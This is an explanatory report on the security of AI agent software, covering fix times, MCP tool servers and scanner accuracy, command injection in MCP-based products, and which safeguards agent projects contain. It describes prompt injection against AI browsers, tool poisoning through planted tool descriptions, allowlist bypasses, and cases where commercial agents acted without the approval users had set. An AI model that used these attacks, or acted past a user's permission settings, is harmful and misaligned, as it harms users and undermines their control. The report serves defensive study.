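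The median time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in the 2025 data to 36 days in the 2026 data. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt sees this as progress because he thinks customers fixed only the easy flaws at first and have now started on the harder ones. The share of flaws fixed also rose, which is consistent with his explanation, but customers might also have become slower or might have cleared some old findings. Brinkley also writes that two serious AI flaws remain open for every one fixed, though his figure of 38.4% fixed implies about 1.6.

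Managers may not realise how much remains unfixed. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently meets its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. That question covered all software, as do HackerOne's figures, which show that organisations can resolve reports faster and still fall behind. The average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62, while the number of valid reports still open rose by 131% in two years.

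### Does formal review prevent these mistakes?

The IBM tests show that formal review does not reliably keep basic mistakes out of agent products. One server let strangers' code connect to any address on the internet, a flaw most security reviewers would consider obvious. The two commercial products resembled OpenClaw and Flowise in having such basic mistakes.

The tests are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. Even if the IBM team had picked its two products at random, finding serious flaws in both would not be very surprising if only a quarter of all such products were flawed, because the chance of picking two flawed ones would be one in 16. The team did not pick at random, and testers are more likely to publish a dramatic result than a dull one.

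Eykholt and colleagues also assume that both products had been through strict review, but they don't describe what the reviewers checked. The agent platform's developers left out most restrictions on purpose because they saw the platform as a place for experiments and expected users to add safeguards before releasing anything. A review could have approved that decision, in which case the failure was due to policy rather than carelessness.

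Not every commercial product gets a formal review. In a March survey by HackerOne (2026), only 66% of respondents said they formally test at least 61% of their AI systems. According to a report quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the security firm CyberCX has tested many systems built mainly by AI, often for organisations that had never developed software themselves.

The evidence is better on whether commercial developers make different kinds of mistakes from open-source developers. Paid testers and open-source researchers both find model-written code running without isolation, unchecked output and excessive permissions. The differences seem to come mostly from where the software runs. Weak separation between customers or projects matters more in hosted products, which put many of them on shared servers. Document permissions matter more in company chatbots, which search internal documents.

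Review probably prevents some harm. NVIDIA's team found its flaws before the applications went into production, when developers could still fix them. Before launching its AI browser, Comet, Perplexity hired the firm Trail of Bits to audit it. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail, and Perplexity has published an account of its response.

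The audit did not eliminate indirect prompt injection in Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, reports another such flaw. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, they disclosed it in August 2025, and later disclosures showed that the problem was industry-wide. It is unclear whether Trail of Bits had already found this flaw and Perplexity had not fixed it, or whether Brave found a new one.

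To measure the effect of review, researchers would have to give the same testers equal time with a random sample of reviewed and unreviewed products, and publish the results even when the testers found nothing. The published engagements were not designed for that comparison.

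## How secure are the tool servers that agents connect to?

The shop's agent needs tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send email. Its developer can write the code that connects each tool, or install a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools or data to agents. Anthropic introduced the protocol in late 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. An MCP server works with any agent that supports the protocol, so developers can choose from tens of thousands of servers written by strangers.

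The agent application contains an MCP client, which requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry gives a tool's name, description and inputs. The application puts these entries into the prompt, so the server's author writes part of the model's input. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which carries it out.

A local server runs on the same computer as the client. The client starts it and communicates with it over standard input and output (stdio), a text channel that operating systems give every program. The server has the same privileges as the client, so one that a programmer installs for a coding agent can usually read any file the programmer can. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives requests over the web. It acts with the credentials its owner gave it, or with an access token a user has approved. If the shop's order server holds an administrator's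 database password, a hijacked agent may be able to do much more than look up orders.

### What the protocol requires

Authorisation is optional under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, so a remote server that lets anyone on the internet call its tools complies with the standard. That makes sense for a server that offers public weather data, but not for one that issues refunds. The latest revision of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026 and was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026).

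The table combines these rules with the official guidance in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*.

| Situation | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| A remote server needs to know who is calling | Use the protocol's scheme, which builds on the OAuth standard for granting access | Recommended |
| A server accepts access tokens | Reject any token that was not issued for this server | Required |
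| A local server needs credentials | Take them from the computer's settings and not through the OAuth scheme | Recommended |
| A user installs a local server with one click | Show the full command and wait for the user's approval | Required |
| A client starts a local server | Confine it to a sandbox with minimal privileges | Recommended |

According to a Model Context Protocol proposal, the maintainers added the consent rule because some clients ran one-click installation commands without showing them to users. The rule lets users refuse a command, but few people can tell whether a command is safe by reading it. A sandbox would protect users who approve a harmful one, but the guidance recommends sandboxing without requiring it.

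Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients may no longer reuse credentials with a different authorisation service, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The revision also removed session identifiers, which attackers could steal to impersonate a user. None of the changes makes authorisation compulsory. According to WorkOS, many developers also still skip an existing requirement to check that a token was issued for the server receiving it.

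### Why scanner percentages mislead

Several companies and researchers have built scanners that look for dangerous MCP servers. To test how reliable these scanners are, Chen, An and colleagues assembled MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 unique servers (*Rethinking MCP Security*, 2026). Most public servers are just code in a repository, so the team used AI agents to install them and to diagnose and repair any failures. More than 37,288 servers ran well enough to answer real protocol requests.

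Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the tool servers as risky, but when Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results also conflicted with one another.

The scanners' precision is measured per alert, and one server can have several alerts, so halving the 96.89% would not give the share of servers with a flaw. Suppose scanners flag 969 of 1,000 servers and 40% of their alerts are true. The table shows three situations that fit these figures.

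| Alerts | True alerts | Servers with a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One per flagged server | 388 of 969 | 388 (39%) |
| Three per flagged server, with the true ones scattered at random | 1,163 of 2,907 | About 760 (76%) |
| Three per flagged server on average, with the true ones all in 100 badly written servers | 1,163 of 2,907 | 100 (10%) |

The headline percentage is the same in every row, but the real share ranges from 10% to 76%. To narrow that range, researchers have to check whole servers or record which server each true alert came from.

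Many false alarms come from confusing a powerful tool with a faulty one. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that Cisco's AI Defense scanner assessed tools by their descriptions instead of their code, and so labelled some unsafe for doing what they were meant to do. A tool that deletes files is dangerous if the agent using it is hijacked, and a developer may be wise not to install it, but it has no flaw that its author could fix in a new version.

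Scanners also miss real threats. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner mcp-scan detected four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers in a test. This result is little evidence of how often scanners miss accidental flaws, but it shows that a clean scan does not prove a server is safe.

### Flaws that survive manual checking

For *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company TrendAI had an AI agent examine more than 19,000 open-source repositories of MCP servers. The agent flagged 17,558 flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers then had a different model review a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining flaws, and they checked by hand the 438 that it kept. Only 93 were exploitable, about 4% of the sample.

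More than half of the 438 were alerts in which the model failed to account for the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database that the server already let its users change. Another 17% concerned missing authentication, which the researchers had told the model to ignore.

The 4% is the share of alerts that were real. Applied to the 15,000 alerts, it gives about 610 flaws, in at most 610 repositories, or roughly 3% of the 19,000. That limit would rise to just over 5% if the reviewing model wrongly discarded 40% of the real flaws, the worst case Oliveira and Fiser consider. They estimate that about 770 repositories are vulnerable, but they get that number by applying the 4% to all the repositories instead of to the alerts.

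The types of flaw they confirmed are more informative than the total:

- **SQL injection** made up 26% of the 93.
- **Remote code execution** made up 22.5%. In many of these cases the server was a wrapper around a well-known command-line program and passed its input on unchecked, which is command injection.
- **Path traversal** made up 19%.
- **Authentication bypass** made up 7.5%. These servers had a login check that did not work.

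Shen and colleagues found the same weaknesses in agent projects. These weaknesses are often easier to prevent in an MCP server because its developer usually knows which operation each tool should perform. For example, a tool that looks up orders can use a parameterised query, whereas LlamaIndex could not because it had to handle open-ended questions.

Signs of AI-written code, such as emoji and large numbers of error checks, appeared in 42.6% of the vulnerable repositories, compared with an estimated 20% or more of repositories overall. Larger projects have more code in which both these signs and flaws can appear, so the comparison does not establish that AI writes less secure servers.

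Researchers disagree most about whether to count missing authentication as an issue. Oliveira and Fiser left it out because most MCP servers have no authentication. In TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, which matches the results with data from four server directories, 5,832 of 9,695 servers (60%) had at least one issue, but 3,573 of those had no issue other than missing authentication. If missing authentication is not counted, the share falls to 23%.

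Even 23% is probably too high. TrendAI calls the remaining issues confirmed, but they come from the earlier analysis, in which most alerts failed the manual check. Excluding missing authentication, there are about 2,900 of these issues, nearly five times as many as the sample implies for twice as many repositories.

A server on an open network needs authentication, but it would add little to a local server that communicates only over stdio, because that server accepts requests only from the program that started it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports network exposure without authentication in 9.57% of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry. The problem is much more common among servers already on the internet. Of the 414 that Padilla (2026) tested in *Exposed by Design*, 91.8% lacked OAuth, although some may use another authentication method.

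To correct for false alarms, Kraishan labelled 414 of the scanner's findings by hand and measured its precision for each type of flaw. This lowered his estimate of the share of servers with a high-severity flaw from 11.14% to about 7.6%.

Two academic studies used other methods. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a general code scanner and an MCP-specific one on 1,899 open-source servers. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries and used their own tool to identify 833 as vulnerable.

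| Study | Servers | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 | 96.89% | Anything existing scanners call risky |
| TrendAI | 9,695 | 23% | Automated findings, apart from missing authentication alone |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | 7.6% | High-severity flaws, mostly missing authentication on a network |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 7.2% | General software vulnerabilities |
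| Oliveira and Fiser, recalculated | 19,000 | About 3% | Exploitable flaws, without missing authentication |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 | 1.2% | Vulnerable servers found by one tool |

The lower estimates differ too much in method to average, but they suggest that a few per cent of public servers have a serious coding flaw. If each server had a 3% chance of such a flaw, an agent that connects to ten servers would have about a 26% chance of connecting to at least one flawed server.

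Exposed secrets are harder to count because TrendAI's list of issues has no category for passwords or keys left in code. Servers can also leak secrets at run time. Padilla found cases of server-side request forgery aimed at the internal address where cloud providers supply credentials to customers' programs.

The CVE database is even less help. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a search for MCP records from January 2025 to February 2026 returned 119 results. Only 36 concerned the protocol, and most of the rest used the same initials for something else, such as a method of packaging chips. Further checks left 24 validated vulnerabilities. A later project used a tool called VIPER-MCP to search about 40,000 repositories and obtained 67 CVEs, according to Adversa AI. That is nearly three times the 24 validated for those 14 months.

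### Choosing a server, and keeping the one you chose

Popularity may be a poor guide to a server's safety. TrendAI found that the average number of issues hardly varied with a server's GitHub stars, development activity or verification badge from a directory. But the comparison seems to cover only servers with at least one issue, so popular servers might still be less likely to have any.

A server's author can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues report it in 5.5% of the servers they studied, while Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions in only 18 of 67,057. The first rate is about 200 times the second, and malicious authors are unlikely to have been that much more common in one collection than in the other. The two teams' detection tools probably used different criteria to distinguish a pushy description from an attack.

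A description that was harmless at installation may become harmful later. Kraishan compared successive versions of servers in the registry and found that 51.1% of those with more than one version had changed what they offer, 40.6% without any notice. Most of these changes are probably ordinary updates. But 4.2% had redirected their web address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. The protocol does not alert clients that have already installed the server, so an operator who approved the original has in effect approved its replacement. Restricting agents to approved versions, as the six agencies advise, would catch a changed package, but not a change on a remote server that keeps its version number.

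### OX Security's finding about local servers

An application starts a local server by running a command, which it usually keeps in a settings file. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that most developers build on, pass that command to the operating system without checking it. This is safe as long as only the user can choose the command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, describes applications in which someone else could choose the command and use it to take over the computer.

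| Who could choose the command | Products | Status according to OX |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who could reach the interface | Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | Reported |
| A logged-in user | LiteLLM; Bisheng, where anyone could register | Patched |
| A user of the web interface | GPT Researcher | Reported |
| Someone who could intercept and alter a request | DocsGPT | Patched |
| Someone who got around a list of permitted commands | Upsonic | Warning issued |
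| An attacker whose text the agent read | Windsurf, a code editor | Reported |

Only three of the ten products had a patch. OX also ran commands on six live platforms, and nine of eleven MCP server directories accepted a test submission that could have been malicious. The directories' weak screening is a separate problem, because a malicious server can do harm even if the command that starts it is ordinary.

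The ten named products and six live platforms are much firmer evidence than the larger numbers in the title. The 150 million downloads include repeated and automatic installations, and many of the applications behind them never let outsiders influence the command. OX describes more than 7,000 servers as "publicly accessible", but flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post sympathetic to OX, reports 7,374 as confirmed vulnerable. The 200,000 figure is an estimate.

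### Protocol flaw or implementer's duty?

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) says the requests began in November 2025, but flyingpenguin dates the contact to January 2026. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX says Anthropic regards the way stdio starts servers as a secure default and considers sanitisation the developer's responsibility. LangChain, FastMCP and Cursor gave OX similar answers.

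The maintainers have a good argument, because the feature is meant to start programs, and most programming languages have a function that does the same and that nobody calls a vulnerability. Unlike the SDK, the application's developer can determine whether a command came from the computer's owner or a stranger. According to the Model Context Protocol security policy, a malicious server also "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so there is little left for the SDK to protect. Four of the ten products also let people use a powerful interface without logging in, which would be a mistake under any protocol.

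OX argues that the mistake is architectural because every developer who builds on the official SDKs inherits the exposure. The same mistake appeared in ten unrelated products, which suggests a common cause. Because a setting looks like data, a developer who lets users edit it may not realise that those users can now run programs. OX says that one change in the SDKs would protect all these products, much as parameterised queries eventually did for databases.

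It proposes two versions of that change. The first is an allowlist of commands in the SDKs. OX's researchers got past the allowlist Upsonic already had and the filters in Flowise, and IBM's testers defeated an allowlist that permitted whole programs. The second is to run only servers declared in a manifest, a list prepared in advance. This should work better, provided that neither web users nor the agent can edit the manifest. It would also restrict platforms designed to let users add their own servers.

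The dispute over the word "vulnerability" affects how problems are reported and who has to deal with them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* refers to a list of intentional behaviours that do not qualify as vulnerabilities. A behaviour on such a list does not count as an SDK flaw that an advisory could describe, so researchers have to report each affected product separately. OX says it made more than 30 disclosures in this way. The maintainers are entitled to define what their software guarantees, but their definition leaves downstream developers to deal with the problem, and some of them may never hear of it.

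According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic added advice after OX's report that developers should use stdio adapters "with caution". This advice helps only those who read it, and the protocol's consent rule does not make up for that, because it assumes that the person who adds a server owns the computer it will run on. In a web application with an open interface, the person who sees the command and clicks "approve" may be the attacker.

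## Which recommended safeguards do agent projects contain?

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the safeguards in 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026.

The 157 projects came from GitHub searches for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", and from curated lists and related repositories. A project qualified if it had at least 100 stars, connected to an LLM, contained something a user could run or install, and let the model act through a channel such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. Nearly half of the projects are coding tools and only 14 serve a specialised field, so the results apply better to programmers' tools than to software like the shop's agent.

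Reviewers read each project's code, documentation, settings and tests. They recorded how the agent could act, which safeguards and tests the project had, and which combinations of features looked risky. Every record had to cite a specific file. Automated searches and LLM summaries helped find candidates, which people then checked. The team did not calculate how often two reviewers agreed, so it is unclear how much the figures depend on individual judgement.

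A safeguard counted if it was visible in the repository, whether or not it worked. PraisonAI's token check and sandbox, both faulty, would have counted. The records also don't show whether operators switch a safeguard on.

### Adoption among projects that need each safeguard

Dai and colleagues report each safeguard as a share of the projects that have the relevant capability, because an agent without a browser, for example, doesn't need browser restrictions.

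| Capability | Projects | Approval or authorisation | Sandboxing | Permission policy | Secret handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | 148 | 92.6% | 69.6% | 66.2% | 63.5% |
| Access to credentials | 155 | 91.6% | 69.0% | 65.8% | 63.9% |
| Access to files | 153 | not given | 69.9% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Plug-ins or MCP servers | 144 | 93.8% | not given | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Control of a browser | 119 | 92.4% | not given | 72.3% | 67.2% |

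A permission policy defines which actions, files or tools the agent may use. Secret handling includes removing passwords from logs and keeping them out of programs that the agent starts.

The percentages in each column hardly vary. Sandboxing appears in 107 of the projects with file access and also in 107 of those with access to credentials. This suggests that the reviewers recorded once per project whether it had a sandbox, wherever they found it. If so, 92.6% is the share of command-running projects that have some approval or authorisation control anywhere, even if they don't ask somebody before running a command. In Cherry Studio, for example, the control is a login token that protects a local programming interface.

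The counts also set bounds on how many projects combine safeguards. Of the 148 projects that run commands, 45 have no sandbox but only 11 have no approval or authorisation control, so at least 34 have such a control but no sandbox. In those projects, a command that gets past the control, or that a careless user approves, runs with no sandbox to contain it. The number of projects with approval or authorisation, a sandbox and a permission policy is between 42 (28%) and 98 (66%).

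### What counts as isolation

Agent projects' sandboxes may differ greatly in how much they restrict. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) sorted 70 agent projects by how they isolate the code they run. A harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and permissions. The last column of the table describes what each isolation method typically allows.

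| Isolation | Share of projects | What the running code can typically reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Everything the agent can reach |
| Separate process | 45% | Often the same files and network, with limits on resources such as memory |
| Container | 31% | Whatever the container's settings allow |
| WebAssembly, a format for running code under tight restrictions | 7% | Only the functions that the host program provides |

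Running code in a separate process can keep a crash from stopping the whole agent, but it offers only weak protection against malicious code. Only 38% of the projects used a container or WebAssembly. The share rises to 83% if separate processes also count as isolation. Dai and colleagues, who count containers, bounded workspaces and restricted modes as sandboxing, report 69.6%. The two studies are compatible, but the 38% figure is a better guide to how many projects could contain an attack. Even a container may not be enough, since IBM's testers found one that placed no limits on outbound connections.

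Wei also looked for records that would help someone investigate an attack. Forty per cent of the projects had no security audit trail, 35% kept only basic text logs, 20% recorded each action with details such as who took it and when, and 5% kept records designed to reveal tampering. The last group comes closest to the six agencies' advice to deny agents write access to their logs. Recording an action doesn't stop it, and Eykholt and colleagues found that monitoring in the commercial products they tested seldom blocked an action before it happened, because blocking would have hindered the agent's performance.

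Three of these percentages (45%, 35% and 5%) are inexact, because none corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 70. The 45% may be 31 projects, or 44%, adjusted so that the column adds up to 100% instead of 99%. That would not explain the other two, which may be estimates. The paper also reports that 89% of projects combine container isolation with structured safety controls, which is impossible if only 31% use containers.

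Wei fixed the list of projects on 23 March 2026, a few weeks after OpenClaw became popular, and identifies 16 of the 70 as variants of OpenClaw or related to it. Projects needed only about 500 lines of code to be included, so some are very small. AI agents helped read the code under human supervision, and people re-examined 15 projects, initially agreeing with 94% of the entries. At least five projects, including OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex, also appear in the larger study, so the two samples are not independent. Wei's figures are good enough to show that only a minority of projects use strong isolation, but not to compare shares that differ by a few points.

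### What commercial vendors document

Outsiders can't inspect most commercial products this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead compiles public information about 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025.

| Documented feature | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
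| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The share of commercial products with sandboxing is less than half the share of open-source projects with it, but this doesn't show that the commercial products are less secure. A vendor may use a sandbox without describing it publicly, while reviewers can find one in an open-source project's code. Staufer and colleagues gave the vendors four weeks to correct the entries, and only four sent substantive comments.

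The gaps still matter to customers, who have to choose a product from the same documentation. Nine of the products had no documented guardrails. Of the 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents, seven had documented guardrails that the customer can set up but no documented sandboxing or other containment. A developer who uses one of these seven has no public information about whether the vendor would contain an agent that gets past the guardrails.

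### Tests that would notice a missing safeguard

Developers often change their software, and a change can disable a safeguard without anyone noticing. Automated tests guard against this. Dai and colleagues looked for four kinds of tests in the 157 projects:

- **Conventional tests**, which check that ordinary functions work, appeared in 137 projects (87.3%).
- **Security or safety tests** appeared in 95 (60.5%). Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, tests that the agent cannot open forbidden sites and that the software removes password fields from its record of a page.
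- **Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team exercises** appeared in 78 (49.7%). Many of these measure whether the agent completes its tasks.
- **Prompt-injection and other adversarial tests** appeared in only 8 (5.1%).

The last figure means that 94.9% of projects lack adversarial tests, but the same paper also puts the share at 97.8%. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The reviewers identified 45 projects in which untrusted content could influence a later action, and 44 out of 45 is 97.8%. The paper calls its percentages shares of "affected projects", which supports this explanation.

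The 5.1% is the more useful figure because the group of 45 is almost certainly too small. Of the 157 projects, 119 control a browser and can therefore read pages that strangers wrote. Even if all eight projects with adversarial tests were among those 119, they would make up less than 7% of them.

The shortage of adversarial tests is less alarming if a project has good security tests. Developers can assume that an attacker has already fooled the model, send a forbidden request to the tool, and check that the software rejects it. This tests the safeguard without an injection or even a model. The 60.5% of projects with security tests is therefore a more relevant figure than the 5.1% with adversarial tests, although a single security test of any kind is enough to count a project in the 60.5%.

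In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly existing tests cover ten popular agents. They focused on the code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, which includes many of the checks between the model and its tools. The tests ran an average of 44% of the lines in this code, and they detected only 34% of the artificial faults that the researchers introduced.

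The ten agents differed widely in how thoroughly they were tested. In Kimi Code, tests ran 93% of the lines and caught 71% of the faults. In RD-Agent, a research tool, they ran 5% of the lines and caught 4% of the faults. Browser Use has the security tests described above, but its tests ran only 28% of the lines and caught 25% of the faults. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable stand-ins for the model, its tools and the services it contacts, which let them simulate many different situations. This suggests that the other agents were tested less thoroughly more because they lacked such stand-ins than because agents are inherently untestable.

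Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 randomly selected points at which the software makes a decision that depends on the model's output. Thirty of these were policy guards, which decide whether to allow an action. Tests covered every possible outcome for only 15 of the 30. The other 15 each had at least one untested outcome, which could be the refusal itself. Policy guards were still the best-tested kind of decision, and tests fully covered only 26% of all 700. Thirty is a small sample, and even full coverage doesn't show that a policy is correct, because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that always gives the same answer. Such a test can show that the software obeys a refusal, but not that the real policy refuses the right actions.

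A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), analysed tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications. It found that developers put more than 70% of their testing effort into deterministic components such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% into the part where the model plans. Only about 1% of the tests involved prompts.

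The emphasis on tools makes sense for security because a limit in a tool's code holds whatever the model does. Neglecting prompts matters more when developers use them as a safeguard. If the shop's developer relies on an instruction never to reveal other customers' orders, and a new version of the model follows it less reliably, no test will detect the change.

### One route guarded, another open

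Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve any refund above £100. The developer adds the approval step to the screen where employees work with the agent. Later, a colleague adds an overnight job that lets the agent clear a backlog of complaints, and this job calls the refund function directly. A reviewer would still record that the project contains an approval step, but the agent can now issue large refunds overnight without a manager's approval.

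Dai and colleagues consider this kind of inconsistency a central weakness in the projects they studied. In 152 of 157 projects (96.8%), the agent had several ways to perform similar actions. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, offers a command line, a shell, file tools, a browser and MCP servers. In 123 projects (78.3%), the reviewers recorded that an action checked in one mode might also be available in another, such as an automatic mode or a programming interface.

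These figures count possible gaps, which the paper explicitly says are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Nobody has counted how many of the 152 projects leave a route unguarded. The evidence that such gaps occur comes from individual cases. In HexStrike AI, one of the 157, the reviewers found no sandbox and an unauthenticated interface through which a request could reach the host computer's shell. Cursor's approval step and AutoGen Studio's authentication had the same kind of gap.

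Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found similar inconsistencies when they tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026:

- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered. In agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, the researchers found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.
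- The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen the setting "Needs approval". A technical log marked the step as not requiring approval. The researchers infer that an LLM had reviewed the action in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept a folder permission for as long as the session existed. A user who reopened an old session also restored its access, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app.

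The finding about ChatGPT seems to conflict with Staufer and colleagues' report that ChatGPT's agent asks before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Both could be correct if OpenAI decides which steps need approval and users cannot add their own. The product may also have changed between the two studies. Creating a draft is a minor action, but the Claude case shows that even a user who reads every approval request may not see every action.

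Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each safeguard to the action or asset it protects instead of to the interface that receives the request. In the shop, the refund function itself should check for a manager's approval, so that the same check covers the employees' screen, the overnight job and any route added later. They also recommend giving each powerful route a test that fails if somebody removes its safeguard.

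Access is harder to restrict when an agent has a shell, because it can use the shell to read files, start programs and contact other computers. A rule built into the file tool does not control what the agent does to files through the shell. Developers have to enforce the rule at a level that covers both, for example with a sandbox that hides the protected files from every program the agent starts. More approval prompts or file rules would therefore only partly solve the problem in the 45 projects that run commands without a sandbox.

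### The eleven safeguards ranked by measured adoption

The table ranks the eleven recommended safeguards by the share of open-source projects that contain them. The figures come from Dai and colleagues unless another source is cited.

| Rank | Safeguard | Measured adoption | What was enough to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Human approval | 137 of 148 projects that run commands (92.6%), combined with authentication and authorisation | A confirmation step or an access check |
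| 1= | Authentication and authorisation | The same combined figure | The same |
| 3 | Control of third-party components | 105 of 144 projects with plug-ins or MCP servers (72.9%) | A list or configuration of the connected components |
| 4 | Sandboxing | 103 of 148 projects that run commands (69.6%) | A container, bounded workspace or restricted mode |
| 5 | Least privilege | 98 of 148 projects that run commands (66.2%) | Rules on permitted actions, files or tools |
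| 6 | Secret handling | 99 of 155 projects that expose credentials (63.9%) | Limits on storing, logging or passing on credentials |
| 7 | Logging and monitoring | About 60% of 70 projects (Wei) | At least a basic text log |
| 8 | Adversarial testing | 8 of 157 projects (5.1%) | A test for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks |
| Unranked | Limits on outbound connections | Measured only for browsers: 87 of 119 (73.1%) | Restrictions on sites, uploads or browser data |
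| Unranked | Screening and marking of untrusted input | Not measured in code; 7 of 30 commercial products document a defence (Staufer and colleagues) | Any documented defence against prompt injection |
| Unranked | Checks on model output | Not measured | |

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly reliable, but the order from third to seventh depends heavily on definitions. Sandboxing would fall to 38%, below logging, if only containers and WebAssembly counted. Logging would fall to about 25% if it required structured records. The third-place ranking is especially generous, because the list of plug-ins may just be the feature through which users add them. No study has measured how many developers restrict agents to approved versions.

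The figure for least privilege is also based on a lenient definition. A project can qualify by giving each type of user a fixed set of rights, which Eykholt and colleagues consider insufficient for agents because untrusted input influences the actions an agent generates. For example, the shop's agent might be allowed to refund any order, when the developer should limit it to the order the current customer is asking about.

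Human approval is probably popular because a confirmation prompt takes much less work to build than a sandbox. It also becomes less reliable as an agent does more, since people who face many prompts tend to grant too much. Michael and Roesner found that the usual alternative in commercial agents was to have an LLM review the actions, which demands less of the user's attention, but an attacker can fool that LLM too. Researchers have proposed better designs. Of the 21 proposals Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforce permissions deterministically, although only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

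These studies give no figure for checks on model output. This is their most serious gap, because unchecked output was the most common single cause of the flaws that Shen and colleagues collected. Xiong and colleagues partly fill the gap with their examination of 700 decision points. The software checked whether the output was present and had the expected structure at 47% of these points, and applied a policy about what to allow at only 4%. Some of the other decisions may also block dangerous output, and one policy check can protect many actions, so the share of decision points with a policy check does not show how many actions are protected.

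## What do developers change after a report, and does the fix hold?

Repository surveys show which safeguards a project has at one moment, but not how its developers respond to a demonstrated attack. Shen and colleagues examined the response to each of the 221 flaws they collected from 50 popular agent projects. Developers took some action on 159 of the flaws, but more than a quarter of those 159 remained exploitable.

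### How quickly developers act

| Response to the report | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Action within 60 days | 133 | 60.2% |
| Action after more than 60 days | 26 | 11.8% |
| Developers acknowledged the risk but changed nothing | 10 | 4.5% |
| Developers ignored or disputed the report | 52 | 23.5% |

Shen and colleagues count both a warning in the documentation and a change to the code as "action." They chose the 60-day threshold themselves because the field has no accepted standard.

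When developers acted, they took a median of 11 days. A quarter of the responses came within two days. The slowest quarter took 50 days or more, and the longest took 209. These times exclude the 62 flaws on which nobody acted. If those flaws are counted as still waiting, the median for all 221 is between 11 and 50 days.

### What they change

Shen and colleagues sorted the responses into six strategies.

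| Strategy | What the developers do | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Add checks that reject dangerous input or permit only safe input | 93 |
| Secure replacement | Rewrite the risky code in a safer way | 34 |
| Security notice | Warn users in the code, the documentation or the running program | 25 |
| Feature removal | Delete the risky feature | 13 |
| Move to an experimental package | Put the code in a separate package and disclaim responsibility for its security | 12 |
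| Isolation | Run the risky code in a container or similar environment | 2 |

The counts add up to 179 because developers sometimes combined strategies. Sanitisation is popular because a developer can add a few checks without redesigning anything, and users keep the feature.

Developers rarely add isolation after a report, which is surprising because Dai and colleagues found some form of sandboxing in about 70% of the projects that run commands. One likely reason for the difference is that many projects offer a container as an optional way to install the whole application, and developers may have added it before anyone reported a flaw.

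### How many fixes work

Shen and colleagues judged that attackers could no longer exploit 104 of the 159 flaws under any circumstances. Another 12 remained exploitable only if the operator misconfigured the software, and 43 remained exploitable however it was configured.

The paper counts the 12 fixes that depend on an operator reading instructions as successes, which gives 116 effective fixes out of 159, or 73.0%. Developers did not properly mitigate 105 of the 221 flaws (47.5%), including 43 where the fix failed and 62 where they took no action. A stricter count would not treat the 12 as successes, because the operator may never read the instructions, and the success rate would fall to 65%.

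Even the stricter figure may be too high in the long run, because some of the filters that Shen and colleagues judged effective may fail later if somebody finds a gap in them.

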